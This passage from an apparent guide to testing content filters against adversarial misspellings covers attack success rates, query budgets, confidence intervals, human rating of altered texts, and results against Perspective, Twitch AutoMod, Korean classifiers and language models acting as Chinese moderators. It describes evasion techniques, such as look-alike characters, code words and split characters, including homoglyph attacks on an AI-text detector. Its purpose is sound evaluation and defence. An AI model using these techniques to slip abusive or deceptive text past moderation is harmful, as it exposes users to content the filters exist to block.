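Suppose the operator of the filter in the worked example lowers its threshold. The filter now catches 470 harmful texts but also flags 60 harmless ones. The attack tool has to push the scores of the harmful texts further down and succeeds with only 188 of them. The attack success rate falls from 60% to 40% and the detection rate under attack rises from 36% to 56.4%, although the classifier has not changed. The false positive rate also rises, from 5% to 12%. A filter that flags everything would have an attack success rate of zero on harmful texts.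 A fair comparison of two filters therefore sets both to the same false positive rate on unaltered texts.

When the threshold changes, the tester has to run the attack again, not just apply the new threshold to the scores of the old altered texts. The greedy search stopped at "dlul plot and tjred jokes" because the score of 41% was below the threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 40%, it would have gone on to misspell "jokes".

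The query budget affects both the result and the ranking of the tools, so a test with 50 queries per text can favour a different tool from a test with no limit. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of searching for word replacements that change a classifier's label. In one setting, with BERT and short film reviews, a search that ranked the words once changed 53.6% of the labels with an average of 58 queries. A greedy search that reconsidered every word at each step changed 78.6% with an average of 214. When the number of queries was limited, the quick searches did better on reviews at small budgets, but the thorough ones overtook them at larger budgets. *PivotAttack* (2026) tested attacks that see only the classifier's decision, with budgets from 50 to 500 queries, and the best attack's lead grew with the budget.

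Attacks that reach the query or time limit also complicate the count. *CERT-ED* records four outcomes (success, failure, skipped and timeout), but its failures include attacks that used up their queries. Suppose that, of the 180 attacks that did not succeed in the worked example, 45 ran out of queries, 15 ran out of time and the other 120 tried everything the search allows. With more queries and time, the attack success rate could have reached 330/450, or 73%. If the tester leaves out the timeouts, it becomes 270/435, or 62%. Readers can do these calculations themselves if the report gives the number of attacks that succeeded, completed the search without success, ran out of queries and ran out of time, which takes one line.

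How much text length affects an attack's success rate depends on the limits placed on the attack. In the tests by Asthana and colleagues, Pruthi's attack, which limits how many words it may change, succeeded in 59% of attempts on short film reviews but only 19% on long ones. DeepWordBug, which may misspell many words, succeeded in 79% and 74%. The two collections had separately trained classifiers, so length may not account for the whole difference, but such a difference would be expected if long reviews contain many more words that point to the right label. DeepWordBug also mostly failed on texts of more than 1,000 words, probably because it was limited to 500 queries. It uses one query per word to rank the words, so it would have had none left for misspellings. Li and colleagues found in *TextBugger* (2018) that length had little effect on the success rate, but their longest texts had 200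 words. Separate results for short, medium and long texts would show whether a filter's apparent robustness comes from the attack's limits.

The constraints on an attack can affect its success rate more than any of the factors above. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier on a collection of Yelp reviews, varying only the permitted replacement words and the checks on the altered text. The attack success rate was 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2%, depending on these constraints. These attacks replaced whole words, but character-level attacks also have constraints, such as rules about the first letter of a word or the number of words. Loose constraints raise the success rate partly by letting through texts that people can no longer read, and a tester has to discount those.

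### The sample and its margin of error

Attacks are slow, so many researchers attack only a sample of the test set. *GenFighter* (2024), for example, calculates clean accuracy on the full test set but the attack results on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. Because the two figures come from different sets of texts, their difference includes some chance variation. Testers can avoid this by also calculating clean accuracy on the sample. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that drawing only correctly classified texts may introduce selection bias. If a tester does this separately for two filters, each filter gets a sample of texts that it already classifies correctly. It is fairer to use one sample for both filters and include the texts that each misclassifies before any attack.

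The labels also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests in a published set of supposedly harmful ones did not break the rules under any reasonable reading. If a filter correctly let such a text through, the test would count it as a mistake.

If the sample is random, a 95% confidence interval shows how far chance may have moved the result. For a share p among n texts it is approximately

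p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In the worked example, p is 0.6 and n is 450 for the attack success rate, so the interval runs from 55.5% to 64.5%. The detection rate under attack is 36% of 500 texts, so its interval runs from 31.8% to 40.2%. With only 50 attacked texts, a success rate of 60% would have an interval from 46% to 74%.

The formula works poorly for very small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics programs can calculate, is better in these cases. According to TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference*, the library attacks ten examples unless the tester asks for more. Six successes in ten attacks give a Wilson interval from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be very informative. By default, the library also takes the examples in order, without shuffling, so all ten might be harmless if the file is sorted by label.

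A test in which no attack succeeds is weak evidence unless the sample is large. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 independent trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ten misspelt copies of one advertisement don't count as ten independent trials. The confidence interval also covers only sampling error. Errors from a weak attack tool, a small query budget or texts unlike those the filter will receive are not included and may be much larger.

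### A curve instead of one number

The result depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do, so a tester should report it for a range of limits on the attacker. Researchers who study image classifiers have recommended this for years. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences gave results for only one size of change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should be built around a curve that plots the share of inputs classified correctly against the size of the permitted change.

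For a content filter, the curve should show the detection rate. At a limit of k edits, this is the share of all harmful texts that the filter caught at first and that the tool did not get past it with k or fewer edits. Suppose that, of the 270 successful attacks in the worked example, 60 needed one edit, 90 needed two, 70 needed three and 50 needed five. The detection rate is then 90% without edits, 78% with up to one, 60% with up to two, 46% with up to three and 36% with up to five.

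*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains how to plot detection rate against the limit on the size of the change with little computation. If an attack looks for the smallest change that works, the tester can run it once and count the successes within each limit. For other attacks, the tester repeats the run with different limits. With a greedy search, the real detection rate at each limit can be lower than the measured rate, but not higher.

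In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) published a curve of this kind for a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. They replaced a growing share of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes and counted how many texts the classifier labeled as human-written.

| Characters replaced | Mean replacements per text | Texts that evaded the detector |
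|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

The share of texts that get past the detector rises most steeply between replacement rates of 5% and 10%, where 15 more replacements per text let another 19% of the texts through. A test at 5% alone would have made the detector look fairly robust, and a test at 20% alone would not have shown that half as many replacements cause most of the loss of accuracy.

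The 59% of texts that withstand look-alike substitution at the flat end of the curve may not be safe from a stronger attack. Carlini and colleagues expect any working attack to reach a success rate of 100% when there is no limit on how much it may change, and they treat a lower ceiling as a sign that something is wrong with the attack. Creanga and Dinu replaced a fixed share of the characters and describe no search for the most damaging ones, so a search might well get more texts through. They also don't state how many texts the curve covers. If it was 100, the Wilson interval for 41% would run from 32% to 51%, and the small differences from 15% on could be chance.

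A curve also helps to compare filters, since one filter may be more accurate than another against a single typo but less accurate against five. For attacks that use queries, the tester can draw a second curve with the query budget on the horizontal axis. This usually requires no extra run if the tester recorded the query at which each attack succeeded.

Both curves make mistakes easier to see. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that the success rate never falls when the limit rises. Small drops can occur by chance when a tool picks its edits at random, and repeating the run with other random seeds will show whether that is the reason. They also advise comparing the attack with random changes. If random typos get a text past the classifier when the search could not, the search needs improvement.

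### What a test report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that readers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. Defaults are part of those records. TextAttack, for instance, sets no query budget and uses the random seed 765 unless told otherwise, and a report that says only "we ran DeepWordBug" leaves readers to guess whether the tester changed either. Another team needs the following to repeat a test:

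- the version of the classifier, the threshold, every preprocessing step, and whether the tool attacked the whole filter or only the classifier;
- the date of the test, if the filter is an online service that its operator may change;
- the source of the texts, how the tester chose them, who labelled them, their language and length, and the number of harmful and harmless ones;
- what the simulated attacker sees (weights, scores or decisions), what counts as success, and how many queries and attempts each text allows;
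- the tool, the library and its version, and all settings, including the permitted edits, the maximum distance and how the tool measures it, the words it skips, the search method, the time limit and the random seed;
- the number of texts in each class that the filter classified correctly before the attack, and the number that the tool attacked;
- the number of successes, failed searches, exhausted query budgets and timeouts, separately for harmful and harmless texts;
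- the detection rate and false positive rate before the attack, and the detection rate under attack at each limit, with confidence intervals;
- the mean number of queries for successful and failed attacks, and the mean share of characters changed;
- how the tester checked that people can still read the altered texts, and how many successes remained after the check;
- a file with one row per text, giving the original, the altered version, both scores, the edits and the queries, which the tester can restrict to other testers if the texts are harmful.

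## Checking that people can still read the altered text

An attack tool checks only whether the filter's decision has changed. In the worked example it counted 270 successes, but some of those altered texts may no longer make sense to anyone. If a visitor turns "dull plot and tired jokes" into "dxvl pqot and tzrjd jkoes", the cinema's website may publish the review, but few readers will understand it well enough to be put off the film. A changed decision therefore counts against a filter only if the intended readers still get the meaning that made the original harmful. Researchers call such an altered text valid.

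A text can also become invalid while staying readable, as when one of the attacks mentioned earlier turned "amateurish" into "enthusiastic". Misspellings do this less often, though changing a single letter can turn "week" into "weak".

### Whether the change must also look natural

Many researchers ask for more than validity. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that the changes be hard for people to notice. A weaker requirement is naturalness, which means that readers believe a person wrote the text and no program altered it.

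Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject small changes and good language as general requirements for attacks. Someone who posts an insult wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't mind if readers notice the odd spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the filter, keeping the meaning and using few queries ahead of both. They acknowledge that spam and fake news get a better response if they read well.

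In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue the opposite, that unnatural texts are not a relevant threat. One of their examples is a phishing email whose awkward wording makes the recipient suspicious. But phishing only works if the recipient trusts the email, while an insult works even if the reader notices the disguise. The two groups mostly have different attackers in mind, so testers should decide whether to keep odd-looking texts based on the attacker they have described. Throwing out readable but odd-looking texts would make an abuse filter seem better than it is, while keeping them could make a fake-review filter seem worse than it is.

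### How readers judged replaced words

Most of the human studies concern attacks that replace whole words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two that are supposed to use synonyms. One of them, TextFooler, turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Readers compared the original and altered texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler scored 3.28 and the other attack 2.70. When readers tried to pick out the altered reviews from a mixture, they were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

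Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on replacement words and added a grammar check, until readers on average roughly agreed that the altered text kept its meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and from 85–95% to 5–15% on four other datasets.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) similarly found that most attacks fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of language tasks, researchers ran 14 attacks and had crowd workers check the results. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) reports that 90% of those automated attacks changed the meaning or confused the people who labelled them. That figure covers many different attacks, so a tester shouldn't apply it to misspellings.

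Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger survey, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants gave the correct label, "positive" or "negative", to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4% for BAE, little better than guessing, and 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below the accuracy on unaltered texts.

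TextFooler therefore did badly when Morris and colleagues asked readers about meaning and quite well when Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about the label. The two studies also used different samples and readers. A review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly negative, and for a content filter, preserving the label usually matters more than preserving the full meaning.

### How readers judged misspellings

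Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often reverse them. These reasons suggest that misspellings look unnatural, but not that they are hard to understand. The survey also lists earlier human evaluations, but it records none by DeepWordBug's inventors, whose attack is the most convenient tool for testing with misspellings.

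The best direct comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who had people score whether altered texts kept their harmful meaning. A score of 2 means all of the selected texts kept that meaning.

| Attack | What it changes | Fake reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | words | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | words | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| DeepWordBug, strength 5 | characters | 2.00 | 1.45 |
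| DeepWordBug, strength 25 | characters | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | characters, plus added words | 1.78 | 1.98 |

Misspelling words preserved a text's meaning better than replacing them did, but not always. Toxic comments lost more of their meaning than fake reviews did, probably because a single word may make a comment toxic, and the attack targets that word. Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, inserts spaces and stray characters, misspells words and adds irrelevant ones. It altered the texts more heavily than the other attacks did, yet nearly all its toxic comments kept their meaning, so edit distance is a poor substitute for asking readers.

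*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) studied how natural altered text seems to readers, comparing Pruthi's misspelling attack with three attacks that replace words. In one film review, the misspelling attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which a reader could take for an ordinary typo. Crowd workers rated about 3,000 sentences from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05 and misspelt ones 2.55. BAE, one of the word-replacement attacks, averaged 2.68, which was not significantly higher than the average for misspellings. The other two averaged about 2.2.

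Whether this makes misspellings suspicious depends on the cutoff. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 30% of the misspelt reviews and 17% of the unaltered ones. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 76% and 61%. The choice of cutoff may also explain much of the gap between two other results. Tonni and colleagues counted only ratings of 4 and 5 and found that readers suspected 27% of all altered texts, while Dyrmishi and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question and found 60%. A report should give the figures for both altered and unaltered texts, since neither means much alone.

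### Filtering out bad examples automatically

Human ratings are slow, and attack tools can produce hundreds of thousands of texts. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) therefore built an automatic filter for altered toxic comments. They used 25 attack recipes that change characters, words or both, and had people rate a random sample of 200 texts after each step.

| After this step | Texts left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
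|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Classifier for natural language | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Two models that judge toxicity | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The unfiltered texts already had a much lower failure rate than the 90% in *Adversarial GLUE*, though the tasks and attacks differ. Zhu and colleagues also defined naturalness generously, accepting anything a person might plausibly write, including "internet language" that breaks school grammar.

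The grammar check removed 50,000 texts without improving either rating. Another reason to leave it out when testing character-level attacks is that a checker that also flags spelling would delete the attacks themselves.

The last step raised the share of toxic texts, but it also removed many toxic ones. If the human ratings hold for the whole collection, the number of toxic texts fell from about 353,000 to 249,000, which means that about 104,000 of the 137,000 texts removed, or three in four, were toxic. The two models that judge toxicity are also classifiers, and the same disguise can fool them. Automatic filtering of this kind gives a cleaner set of attacks but may discard the most effective ones, so a tester should have people read a sample of both the removed and the kept texts.

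### The point at which disguise loses the readers

The more an attacker alters a text, the less likely the filter is to catch it, but the fewer people can read it. Algospeak is language that people alter to get past automatic moderation while keeping it understandable to a broad audience. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) introduce the term "Majority Understandable Modulation" for the amount of alteration beyond which further changes still help evade the filter but most people can no longer understand the text.

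Let U(d) be the share of readers who can recover the meaning when the writer has altered the text to degree d, and D(d) the probability that the filter flags it. For a single text, the point is the smallest d at which U(d) falls below 50%. The average over many texts gives the overall figure. Fillies and colleagues expect U to follow an S-shaped curve,

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where β is the point at which half the readers are lost and α sets how steeply understanding falls around it. Readers who share more background with the writer have a larger β. The attacker's best choice is the d that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)), roughly the share of the audience that the message both reaches and makes sense to.

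With invented figures for a set of five-word film reviews, the calculation looks like this:

| Words misspelt | Readers who understand | Reviews flagged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 29% |
| 2 | 92% | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| 4 | 45% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 17% |

Most readers can't understand a text once four words are misspelt, and the attacker does best with three. A test that allowed five misspelt words would record the lowest detection rate, 15%, but few people could read those texts.

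Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of common misinformation about COVID-19. A researcher altered each sentence using seven strategies, including misspellings, emoji, paraphrase and code words, at five levels of alteration from about 10% to 50%, starting with the most influential words. This produced 700 texts. Seven language models then classified each text as misinformation or not and, in a separate experiment, tried to reconstruct the altered words.

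An average of 2.7 code words was enough to hide half the statements from GPT-4o mini, but even one code word cut correct reconstructions to 40%. With misspellings that produced unknown words, the model still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level and could reconstruct most of the words. On this evidence, common misspellings lose the writer few readers but do little to hide the text from a large language model.

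The main weakness is that the models stood in for human readers as well as for the filter. A model may fail on a code word that every member of a community knows, or decode a misspelling that would stop a person. Reconstructing words is also a stricter test than understanding a sentence. The estimates for misspellings are particularly unreliable because the S-shaped curve fitted them badly. For two models, it put the loss of understanding at less than zero altered words, which is impossible. Even for code words, the detection threshold for GPT-4o mini is 2.7 in one table and 3.7 in another. A tester can still use the definition, but would need to get the numbers from human readers.

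### Correcting the worked example

Suppose readers check the 270 altered texts that got past the filter and reject 40% of them, or 108, as unreadable or no longer harmful. That leaves 162 valid successes, so the valid attack success rate is 162/450, or 36%, instead of 60%. The detection rate under attack rises from 36% to (450 − 162)/500, or 57.6%, because the 108 rejected texts now count as failed attacks.

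This correction probably overstates the filter's detection rate. The tool stopped at the first version that changed the label, so it didn't go on to search for a readable version of those 108 texts. The tester can rerun the search on those texts, excluding the rejected versions. If it found a readable version of every one, the detection rate would return to 36%. Until then, the detection rate against this tool is somewhere between 36% and 57.6%, and a report should give both figures.

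Readers can check a random sample instead of every text. If they read 100 of the 270 and reject 40, the 95% confidence interval for the rejected share runs from about 30% to 50%. The corrected detection rate then lies between about 52% and 63%.

### A rating procedure

The raters should resemble the people the message is for. They need to know the language and the platform's slang well, because someone who never reads such messages may judge a text unreadable that the platform's users would understand at once. The testers are unsuitable as raters because they have seen the originals. Three raters per text is a common minimum. Raters who will have to read abusive material should be told beforehand and be free to stop.

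Each rater gets a shuffled mixture of altered and unaltered texts, both harmful and harmless, and never two versions of the same one. The unaltered texts show how often raters reject a text for reasons unrelated to the attack. Tonni and colleagues also put three sentences into every batch of 53 to check that raters were paying attention. The questions for the cinema's reviews could be these:

| What the rater sees | Question | Answer |
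|---|---|---|
| Altered text alone | What does this say in ordinary spelling? | free text |
| Altered text alone | Is the review positive or negative? | positive, negative, can't tell |
| Altered text alone | Did a person write this, or did a computer alter it? | 1 to 5 |
| Altered text and original | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 1 to 5 |

For an abuse filter, the second question becomes whether the text breaks the platform's rule, phrased in the rule's own words. The first two answers determine whether the attack is valid. The third matters only if the attacker needs the readers' trust. The last question must come at the end because a rater who has seen the original can read almost any misspelling. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking whether the two texts are "similar", since people may call two sentences similar even when one decisive word differs.

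Raters will disagree, and the report should state how much. When raters sort texts into categories, the usual measures of agreement correct for chance. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of texts on which they agree and C is the share expected by chance. If each rater accepts 70% of the texts and rejects the rest, C is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so agreement on 85% of the texts gives a kappa of 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and missing answers.

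Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement on 1-to-5 scales as the average distance of the ratings from their median. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5, for example, have a median of 3 and distances of 1, 0 and 2, so the disagreement is 1. The maximum for three raters is 1.33. Their crowd workers averaged 0.61 and agreed completely on only 43 of 315 sentences. Three colleagues who rated a smaller sample disagreed about as much, averaging 0.65, so the main cause is probably that people differ about what looks suspicious, not that the crowd workers were careless.

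The tester must also decide in advance how to combine several raters' answers into one verdict. Zhu and colleagues required three raters to be unanimous and asked a fourth to settle any disagreement. If each reader independently has a 70% chance of understanding a text, a majority of three will accept it 78% of the time, but all three will do so only 34% of the time. Requiring all three to understand therefore rejects many texts that most of the audience would understand. It is safer to publish the share of raters who understood each text along with the verdict, so that others can apply a different rule.

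## What tests of moderation filters have found

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers that researchers had trained themselves, often on film reviews. Filters on real platforms are harder to test because they may return only a decision, and the platform may ban an account that keeps sending abuse. Researchers who study moderation have therefore mostly altered texts by hand or by fixed rules instead of running a search program. Their results vary widely, from a loss of five percentage points to a complete failure to catch messages altered in a certain way. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests.

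### Early tests on English comments

Perspective is a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine toxic phrases from the service's demonstration website and altered the offensive words by hand, putting dots or spaces inside a word, doubling a letter or swapping two letters (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The average score fell from 85% to 14%. Every original scored at least 79% and every altered version at most 20%, so a filter with a threshold of 50% would have blocked all nine originals and none of the altered versions.

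A test on nine phrases can show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In the attack Hosseini and colleagues describe, the attacker tries one change after another and sees the exact score each time. Perspective was somewhat more robust when they altered the toxic words at random. The tests on film reviews found a similar difference between searched edits and random typos. Hosseini and colleagues also found that a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could collect working misspellings and then stop querying.

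In a second experiment, they kept the original spelling and added "not" to the same nine phrases. The average score fell only to 76%, although most of the phrases now meant the opposite. Perspective seems to have reacted mainly to particular words, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed their meaning.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, simulated an attacker who never sees a score. From 1.8 million public comments with toxicity labels, they extracted the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. They then altered these words wherever they appeared in the test texts, each time picking one of three rules at random. The rules scrambled the middle of the word, replaced some letters with look-alikes, or replaced the word with the most similarly spelt one in a dictionary. They also copied harmless passages from each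 comment to its end, to dilute the toxic part. Together, these changes lowered the detection rate of every classifier:

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single words | 82% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| fastText | 90% → 49% | 63% → 35% |
| ELMo | 89% → 57% | 60% → 35% |
| BERT | 91% → 60% | 72% → 34% |

The added passages caused an unknown part of the loss, so these figures overstate the effect of the misspellings alone. Logistic regression did worst because it has one weight for each word in its vocabulary and cannot use misspelt ones. fastText builds the vector of an unknown word from parts of the word, and ELMo builds it from the word's characters, but both lost at least 24 points. BERT had a clear lead on the unaltered tweets, but the attack removed it entirely.

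Kurita and colleagues also checked whether readers still found the altered comments toxic. Ten people rated 200 comments and judged the original more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. But half of the 200 comments were originally harmless. If all of those cases were in the toxic half, the changes made 28% of the toxic comments less toxic.

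HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, made spelling a standard part of testing. It contains about 3,700 short texts in groups that each test one way of writing, including ordinary misspellings and digits in place of letters. A low score in one group shows the developer which weakness to work on, while a single accuracy figure would hide it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, cite HateCheck as evidence that small spelling changes can severely reduce a classifier's performance. They also used Perspective to measure how toxic their rewritten sentences were, eight years after the first attack on it.

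### Twitch's AutoMod

Streamers on Twitch, a live video platform, can filter their chat with AutoMod, a machine learning tool. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up channels that only they could see and sent about 107,000 comments from four research datasets through the filter between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the accounts that sent the messages, so the team needed about 30 accounts.

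AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments at its strictest setting, before anyone altered the spelling. In two collections where the hate is mostly implicit, it caught 6% and 7%. In one of these, moving from the lowest active level to the highest raised the share caught only from 5.3% to 6.4%.

Two further experiments show that AutoMod, like Perspective in 2017, depends heavily on particular words. Shukla and colleagues replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive comments that had contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed. AutoMod then blocked all of them. They also had GPT-4o write educational or friendly sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, and AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at its strictest setting. This dependence on particular words probably makes the filter fragile when someone misspells them.

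One test of AutoMod used 50 sensitive phrases. For each phrase, GPT-4o wrote one sentence that contained it unchanged and six that contained it in altered form, each following a different rule. AutoMod blocked every sentence with an unaltered phrase. It blocked 42% of the sentences in which the phrase was respelled but kept its pronunciation, about 20% of those with extra spaces or punctuation in the phrase, 14% of those that combined methods, 4% of those with symbols in place of some letters, and none of those with the phrase spelled backwards.

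With 50 phrases, the Wilson interval for the 42% runs from 29% to 56%. The intervals for spaces, punctuation and combinations overlap so much that their order could be due to chance. GPT-4o also wrote a different sentence for each version, so the surrounding words varied along with the spelling. The team did not have readers check the altered phrases. Few people would recognise "lufituaeb" as "beautiful" in a fast-moving chat, so the result for reversed letters is weak evidence about realistic attacks.

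The initial detection rate of 100% applies only to 50 phrases that AutoMod already recognised. The results for the altered versions, between 58% and 100%, are therefore success rates for the attack, not detection rates for hateful messages in general. AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful comments in the main test, so most of their writers would have had no reason to change the spelling.

The exceptions were a few very common slurs, which AutoMod caught in every altered form except the reversed one. Twitch may have collected variants of these words, or the training data may have contained many of them. The choice of words can change the result as much as the choice of edits, so a test report should give separate results for common and rare words.

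### Korean

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, each with a consonant, a vowel and often a final consonant. Writers can change one letter within a block and still be understood. Unicode normally encodes each block as one character, so changing a letter counts as a single edit but gives the classifier a different syllable.

Lee and colleagues used disguised texts from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps to derive rules for altering Korean. They sorted the rules into five categories and applied two to four rules to each sentence in a collection of toxic sentences and their neutral counterparts. The resulting dataset, KOTOX, has about 6,900 pairs, including 690 for testing. For each category, the table gives an English equivalent and the share of texts altered that way that one classifier, HateBERT, misclassified.

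| Category | English equivalent | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | crazy cat → krazy kat | 27% |
| Appearance | good plot → g00d pl0t | 29% |
| Other scripts and languages | see you tomorrow → see you mañana | 29% |
| Order of syllables and spacing | funny sentence → fnuny sentnece | 35% |
| Added symbols and emoji | good plot → good ♡ °plot° | 36% |

These figures come from a version of HateBERT trained on KOTOX, so they show which alterations remain difficult after training, not how a filter without that training would perform. Every text contains at least two kinds of alteration, so some errors in each row are also counted in another. The two-point spread among the first three categories could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the last two is probably real.

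Classifiers that had trained only on ordinary Korean did much worse on the altered texts:

| Classifier | F1 on ordinary text | F1 on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R | 0.95 | 0.54 |

XLM-R, a multilingual model, was the best classifier on ordinary text but the worst on altered text, where its score was close to what guessing would achieve when half the texts are toxic. Lee and colleagues conclude that multilingual training gives no protection. The tokeniser may be part of the reason. HateBERT's vocabulary comes from English, so it probably splits even correctly spelled Korean into tiny pieces, and an altered syllable changes less of its usual input. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

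Korean readers can still read the text despite heavy alterations. When three native speakers restored 500 altered sentences to normal spelling, their versions scored 82 out of 100 for how closely the characters matched the original. GPT-4.1, given five examples, scored 53 on the neutral sentences. This gap suggests that an attacker can change a text a lot before it becomes unreadable to Korean readers.

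### Chinese

Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. 加 ("add") contains 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A writer can replace it with its two parts, 力口, or with カロ, two Japanese letters that look almost the same as those parts. Each replacement has an edit distance of two (one substitution and one insertion).

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these two methods to test twelve general language models instructed to act as moderators, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models had to label each text as hostile to a group, abusive to a person, benign, or dependent on context. The benchmark has 980 texts, each with altered versions. It presents them as text and, to models that accept images, also as images.

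Across 176,916 comparisons between an original text and an altered version, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. These losses are small compared with the Korean ones, but the models were not very accurate to begin with. The results for each label imply an overall accuracy of about 50% on the original texts and about 45% on the altered ones.

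The five-point drop is also the net result of larger changes in both directions. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. This loss amounts to 12 percentage points of accuracy, so they must have gained about seven points on texts they had previously got wrong. Many of those gains are probably luck, since an altered spelling is unlikely to have helped the models understand the texts. The 24.3% of correct decisions lost is closer to an attack success rate, though it includes cases where a model changed "hostile" to "abusive" and a filter would have blocked the text anyway. The labels are also uncertain, since two annotators agreed only moderately beyond chance (a kappa of 0.33) before they reconciled their answers.

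Wang and colleagues marked the words that decide each text's label and altered either these words, the rest of the text, or both:

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the text | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Deciding words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

As with BERT and film reviews, changing the deciding words does more damage than changing the rest of the text, but the difference is smaller. When the whole text was altered, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 12.5 percentage points. Altering only the rest of the text raised the false alarm rate by 4.8 points, about as much as altering the deciding words. Some models may flag text just because the writing is odd, which would penalise people who write unusually for innocent reasons.

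The effect of each kind of disguise depends on whether a model receives the characters as text or as an image. On a smaller set of 157 texts, models given text kept 84% of their correct decisions when the writer had split characters into parts, but only 76% when the writer had used symbols from other scripts. Models given images kept 78% with split characters and 81% with symbols from other scripts. In an image, the katakana カロ looks like 加, but as text the two have no characters in common. Only ten of the twelve models accepted images, so the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same models.

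Two annotators saw 572 altered forms of single characters without any context and named the original character in 99% of their answers.

### Why the results differ

The tests use different measures and different starting points, so their figures don't form a ranking:

| Filter | How the researchers made the edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, English | by hand, with the scores visible | average score of 85% | 14% |
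| BERT, English tweets | by rule, with added text | detection rate of 72% | 34% |
| AutoMod, English | by rule, using GPT-4o | 100% of messages blocked | 0–42% |
| XLM-R, Korean | by two to four rules per text | F1 of 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Twelve language models, Chinese | by one kind of rule per text | accuracy of about 50% | about 45% |

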